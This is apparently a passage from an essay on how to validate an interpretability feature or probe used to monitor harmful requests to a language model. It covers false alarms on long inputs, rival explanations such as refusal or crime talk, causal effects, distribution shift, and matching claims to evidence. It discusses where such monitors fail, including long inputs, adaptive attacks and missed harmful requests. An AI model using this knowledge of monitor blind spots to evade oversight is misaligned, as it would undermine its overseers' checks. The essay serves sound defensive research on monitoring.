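False alarms are more likely on long messages because the detector uses the highest activation on any token. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 20-token question sets off a false alarm 0.2% of the time and a 5,000-token document does so 39% of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that existing kinds of probe performed badly when inputs went from short to long. New designs helped with length, but broad generalisation also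 required training on varied data.

### Testing rival concepts

A random sample of real traffic shows how well the feature works, but may not show why, because harmful requests also tend to mention crime and the model tends to refuse them. After the test on short questions, at least three explanations remain: the feature responds to harm, to talk of crime, or to whatever the model is about to refuse. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available tests can't separate an equivalence class.

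The team can separate them with messages on which the explanations make different predictions:

| Message | If it tracks harm | If it tracks crime | If it tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a better title for a story about a burglary, and the model answers | silent | fires | silent |
| A harmful request without any crime words, which the model wrongly answers | fires | silent | silent |
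| A harmless medical question that the model needlessly refuses | silent | silent | fires |

The middle row matters most for safety. If the feature only tracks refusal, it gives no information beyond the model's own behaviour, because it will not activate on the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

The team should write these messages in several formats and languages, with harmful and harmless versions in each, as in the repaired tests of evaluation awareness. Six formats with 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages each would require 1,200 labels. These messages are too artificial to estimate how well the feature works overall, but the team can use them to find the format where it fails, so it should report the worst result as well as the average.

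### When the claim is causal

A monitor only needs the feature to go along with harm. Suppose the team also wants to say that the model *uses* the feature when it refuses. Joshi and colleagues recommend starting from the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. Here it could be the average, over harmful requests in the target usage, of

P(refusal) − P(refusal with the feature set to zero)

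If activations at one layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the tested conditions. Neither result shows that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse).

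Whether the effect carries over to other inputs is a question about transportability, the part of causal theory that deals with moving a result from one population to another. In the simplest case, the effect depends only on the format z of the message, and then

effect in real usage = Σ (effect in format z) × (share of format z in real usage)

Setting a feature to zero might lower the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on short questions and by 10 in long conversations. If 90% of the test prompts are short questions and the rest are long conversations, the average effect is 37 points. If real harmful requests are 20% short questions and 80% long conversations, the average effect on them is 16 points. This second estimate is accurate only if the tested prompts in each format resemble real requests, and the effect can't be estimated this way for a format that nobody tested.

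A 16-point effect does not show what the feature does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, using an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The brief silencing disturbs areas further along, so it overstates what the region itself contributes. In language models, removing a component can instead understate its contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss, and by different amounts on different inputs. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

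### Where the existing proposals disagree

Joshi and colleagues judge a claim by whether it has the kind of evidence it needs. The claim that a feature predicts harm requires only evidence of association, so good observational evidence can fully support it. They include the Gemini paper among their examples of careful wording. It reports that probes "fail to generalize" and makes no claim about what the model represents.

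Mechanistic Validity, an online framework last updated in May 2026 and published without named authors, takes a different view. It sorts about 27 criteria into five types of validity, which Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts roughly as these questions:

- Construct: is the thing that the claim names a coherent concept?
- Measurement: is the instrument trustworthy?
- Internal: does the evidence show that the component does the computation?
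- External: does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions?
- Interpretive: does the evidence license the story that researchers tell about it?

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* grades claims on five levels, from Proposed through Causally suggestive, Mechanistically supported and Triangulated to Validated. The weakest type of evidence sets the level, so an excellent experiment can't make up for an unreliable measurement. There are two further verdicts, Underdetermined for claims with equally good rivals and Disconfirmed for claims that the evidence contradicts.

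A claim stays at Proposed, the framework's lowest level, without evidence that disrupting the component changes the behaviour. The company could therefore sample its traffic perfectly and show that the feature catches 95% of harmful requests, and its claim would still be Proposed. This requirement makes sense for claims that a component carries out some computation, which the framework was built for. It is the wrong standard for a monitor, for which Joshi and colleagues' view is more useful.

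The same difference affects how to read the framework's rating of SAE features. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places them as a class between Proposed and Causally suggestive. Its reasons include that tests on related concepts are rare, top-activating examples cover only part of a feature's behaviour, and retraining an SAE often produces different features. The first two are serious problems for the company. The third matters if the team claims the model has a harmfulness variable, but much less if the team only wants to run this one feature from this one SAE.

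The framework's individual criteria are more useful than its labels. The labels are weak on sampling, since only Validated requires a representative distribution. To be Triangulated, a mechanism must appear either in two sets of prompts that the researchers did not use to discover it or in two sizes of the same model, so two more sets of short English questions would apparently be enough. The framework's pages also contradict each other. According to one page, Triangulated ranks below Mechanistically supported and no published paper has reached Validated. The other page reverses that order and lists a study of modular addition in a toy model as Validated.

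Other proposals concern how researchers run and report the tests. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes that they register a prediction before anyone generates the test data, which would stop them from choosing the pass mark afterwards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model searches the written account of a circuit for evidence on each item of a checklist. Such a tool could detect that a paper has no log of exclusions, but not that an existing log is incomplete.

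Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes a closely related mistake in how people judge humanities essays written by AI systems. A historical report may pass every check of its facts and citations while its central argument merely repeats another scholar's. If people then call the report an established interpretation, they claim more than the checks showed, without new evidence. Jing calls this standing substitution. Researchers do the same when they call a feature "the harmfulness feature" because it scored well on 200 questions. Jing also asks for a named person or body that will answer objections and withdraw the claim if it fails. The technical proposals mostly lack one.

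### How reliable the count of overstated claims is

Joshi and colleagues base part of their case on a pilot study in which about half of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supported. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, copied out its claims and used a codebook to place the method and the wording on the causal ladder. People checked 43 of the 186 claims against the original papers, and 84% of those needed no correction.

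Of the claims with a valid score, 41.1% were one rung too strong and 12.4% were two rungs too strong. Overly strong claims were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain them. In the average paper on circuit discovery, 64% of the claims were too strong, compared with 35% in the average applied paper, but there were only seven applied papers.

The share depends heavily on the coding. It fell from 53.5% to 47.0% when the researchers excused phrases like "the circuit" that may just be names, and it was 41.9% when they ran the same Claude model again with a fixed prompt. Agreement among the seven models about the strength of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. Hedges also don't affect the coding, so "may encode" counts as "encodes".

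A list of approved verbs won't solve the problem, as "encodes" shows. The paper's codebook puts the word on the top rung, but its checklist for researchers files it under association. Readers can't tell which meaning an author intends, so it is safer to state the measured quantity and the inputs. The checklist asks for both, and has a line for where the result applies "and not beyond".

### Judging a feature by its usefulness

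Many researchers would rather skip this debate and ask whether the feature is useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research should be judged by the decisions it makes possible. They complain that researchers compare interpretability methods mainly with one another, and want them compared with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning. In 2025, Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues similarly argued for choosing measurable proxy tasks and using the results to decide which methods to pursue.

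Judging a feature by its usefulness has clear advantages. A team that compares its feature with a keyword list may learn in an afternoon that the list works better, without having to settle what the feature represents. A feature's usefulness also doesn't depend on whether harmfulness is one variable or several. The approach has produced usable results too, since the findings on Gemini probes informed monitors that Google now runs in its products. The researchers tested those probes on long inputs, multi-turn conversations and attacks that adapted to the probe, because a product has to handle all of these.

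Whether usefulness avoids the sampling problem depends on where someone measures it. If the company runs the feature on a month of real traffic, the downstream test is a sample of the target usage, so the gap between test and use nearly disappears. If it uses a public collection of jailbreaks, it still has to check whether those jailbreaks resemble what its users send. Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to proxy tasks, arguing that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal. Orgad and colleagues partly accept this, since their criteria include realistic settings and generalisation, but they do not say how to choose the settings.

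Even in a trial on real traffic, reviewers see only the harmful requests that the feature catches and its false alarms, not the harmful requests it misses. A monitor that catches 30% of harmful requests with few false alarms may feel more useful than one that catches 80% with many, and nobody will complain about the 70% that the first one misses. To find those requests, the company has to label messages that the feature did not flag, as in the sampling exercise.

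Some concepts, such as deception by a model that nobody has caught deceiving, have no downstream test yet. *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts Nanda's view with Leo Gao's. Gao defends a long-term bet on finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, hoping that deeper understanding will survive changes to the model. Such circuits would help most where no downstream test exists, but a circuit found on a narrow set of templates would have its own sampling problem.

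### Private, shifting and expensive

Outside researchers usually can't see real usage, so their best option is a public collection such as WildChat, which holds a million messages from people who let researchers use their data in return for free access to OpenAI's models. People with something to hide had good reason to avoid WildChat, so it may be a poor guide to harmful requests. A result on WildChat is still much better evidence than a result on questions the team wrote itself, as long as the paper names the source. Companies can go further by labeling messages internally and publishing only the definition, the sampling plan and the rates.

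Nobody agrees on where "real usage" begins and ends, but no one needs a boundary that covers all use of language models. The company only needs one for its app from March to May, and anyone who runs a different product can ask how their users differ from the app's.

Change over time is a harder problem. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided English WildChat messages from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods. On a similarity measure that approaches 1 when two collections are alike, earlier and later messages averaged 0.54, while random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. In the examples they read, later messages tended to be longer and give more detailed formatting instructions.

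They also fine-tuned small models on older messages and compared their answers with those of models whose training data ran up to the test period. Averaged over three base models, the models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. The study's headline average loss rate of 73% comes mostly from comparisons between user groups and between places, where the models with mismatched data lost about 88%. User groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than time periods on the similarity measure, so the measure poorly predicts how much performance will suffer. Part of the contrast may also come from the design, since in the comparisons between time periods, the models with up-to-date data had also been trained on the older messages.

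These results show that a sample from last spring may not represent this autumn's messages, but not how fast a feature's accuracy decays, because Seegmiller and Preum did not test any detectors. The company can monitor precision with a fairly small amount of labelling. If it labels 300 flagged messages a month, it should find about 25 harmful ones if precision is still 8.3%, but only about seven if precision has fallen to 2.4%. That difference is clear enough to justify a new full test. The company should also keep labelling some unflagged messages, since a loss of sensitivity may not show up among the flagged ones. A new version of the model needs a new test straight away.

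The 8,000 sampled messages and the 1,200 crossed ones would take about 150 hours at a minute each, before any rechecking. That is feasible for a company that monitors millions of people, but not for a doctoral student with 50 interesting features. The student shouldn't have to do it, because they can make a smaller claim.

### Matching the evidence and the wording to the use

| What someone wants to do with the feature | Evidence to ask for |
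|---|---|
| Suggest an idea for further research | Results on the tested prompts, with the prompts published |
| Say that it detects harm in several formats | Harm crossed with format, rival concepts, log of exclusions |
| Choose which messages get a slower check | A random sample of real messages, workload, monthly rechecks |
| Block messages automatically | The same, with false-alarm rates for each language and group of users |
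| Treat silence as a sign that all is well | A lower limit on sensitivity, including against people who try to evade the feature |

The last use is the most demanding. If 0.1% of messages are harmful and the feature has 50% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, a message that does not activate it still has a 0.051% chance of being harmful, so the company learns very little from the lack of activation.

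A narrow claim about the feature might read:

> On 200 harmful and 200 harmless short English questions that we wrote, this feature's activation separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.97. We have not tested other formats or languages.

A claim of middling breadth needs more room:

> In six formats and three languages, this feature responds more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Its AUROC ranges from 0.95 on short questions to 0.71 in long documents. It also fires on some crime fiction. We left out 140 of 1,340 prompts because our software could not process them. We have not tested the feature on real traffic.

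A broad claim, with the figures from the sampling example, would be:

> Among messages sent to our app from March to May 2026, this feature flags between 34% and 56% of requests that meet our written definition of harmful, and 2% of other messages. About 1 in 40 flagged messages is harmful. We will repeat the test whenever the model changes or precision falls in the monthly check.

The broad claim covers the most inputs but has the worst numbers. They fall short of the 70% pass mark, so the team can't shorten the claim to "this feature tracks harmful requests in real usage". If the team has also run the intervention, it can add that setting the feature to zero lowers refusals on such requests by an estimated 16 points. It should not say "the model represents harmfulness here" until it has ruled out the rival concepts and can explain what the rest of the model does with the feature.
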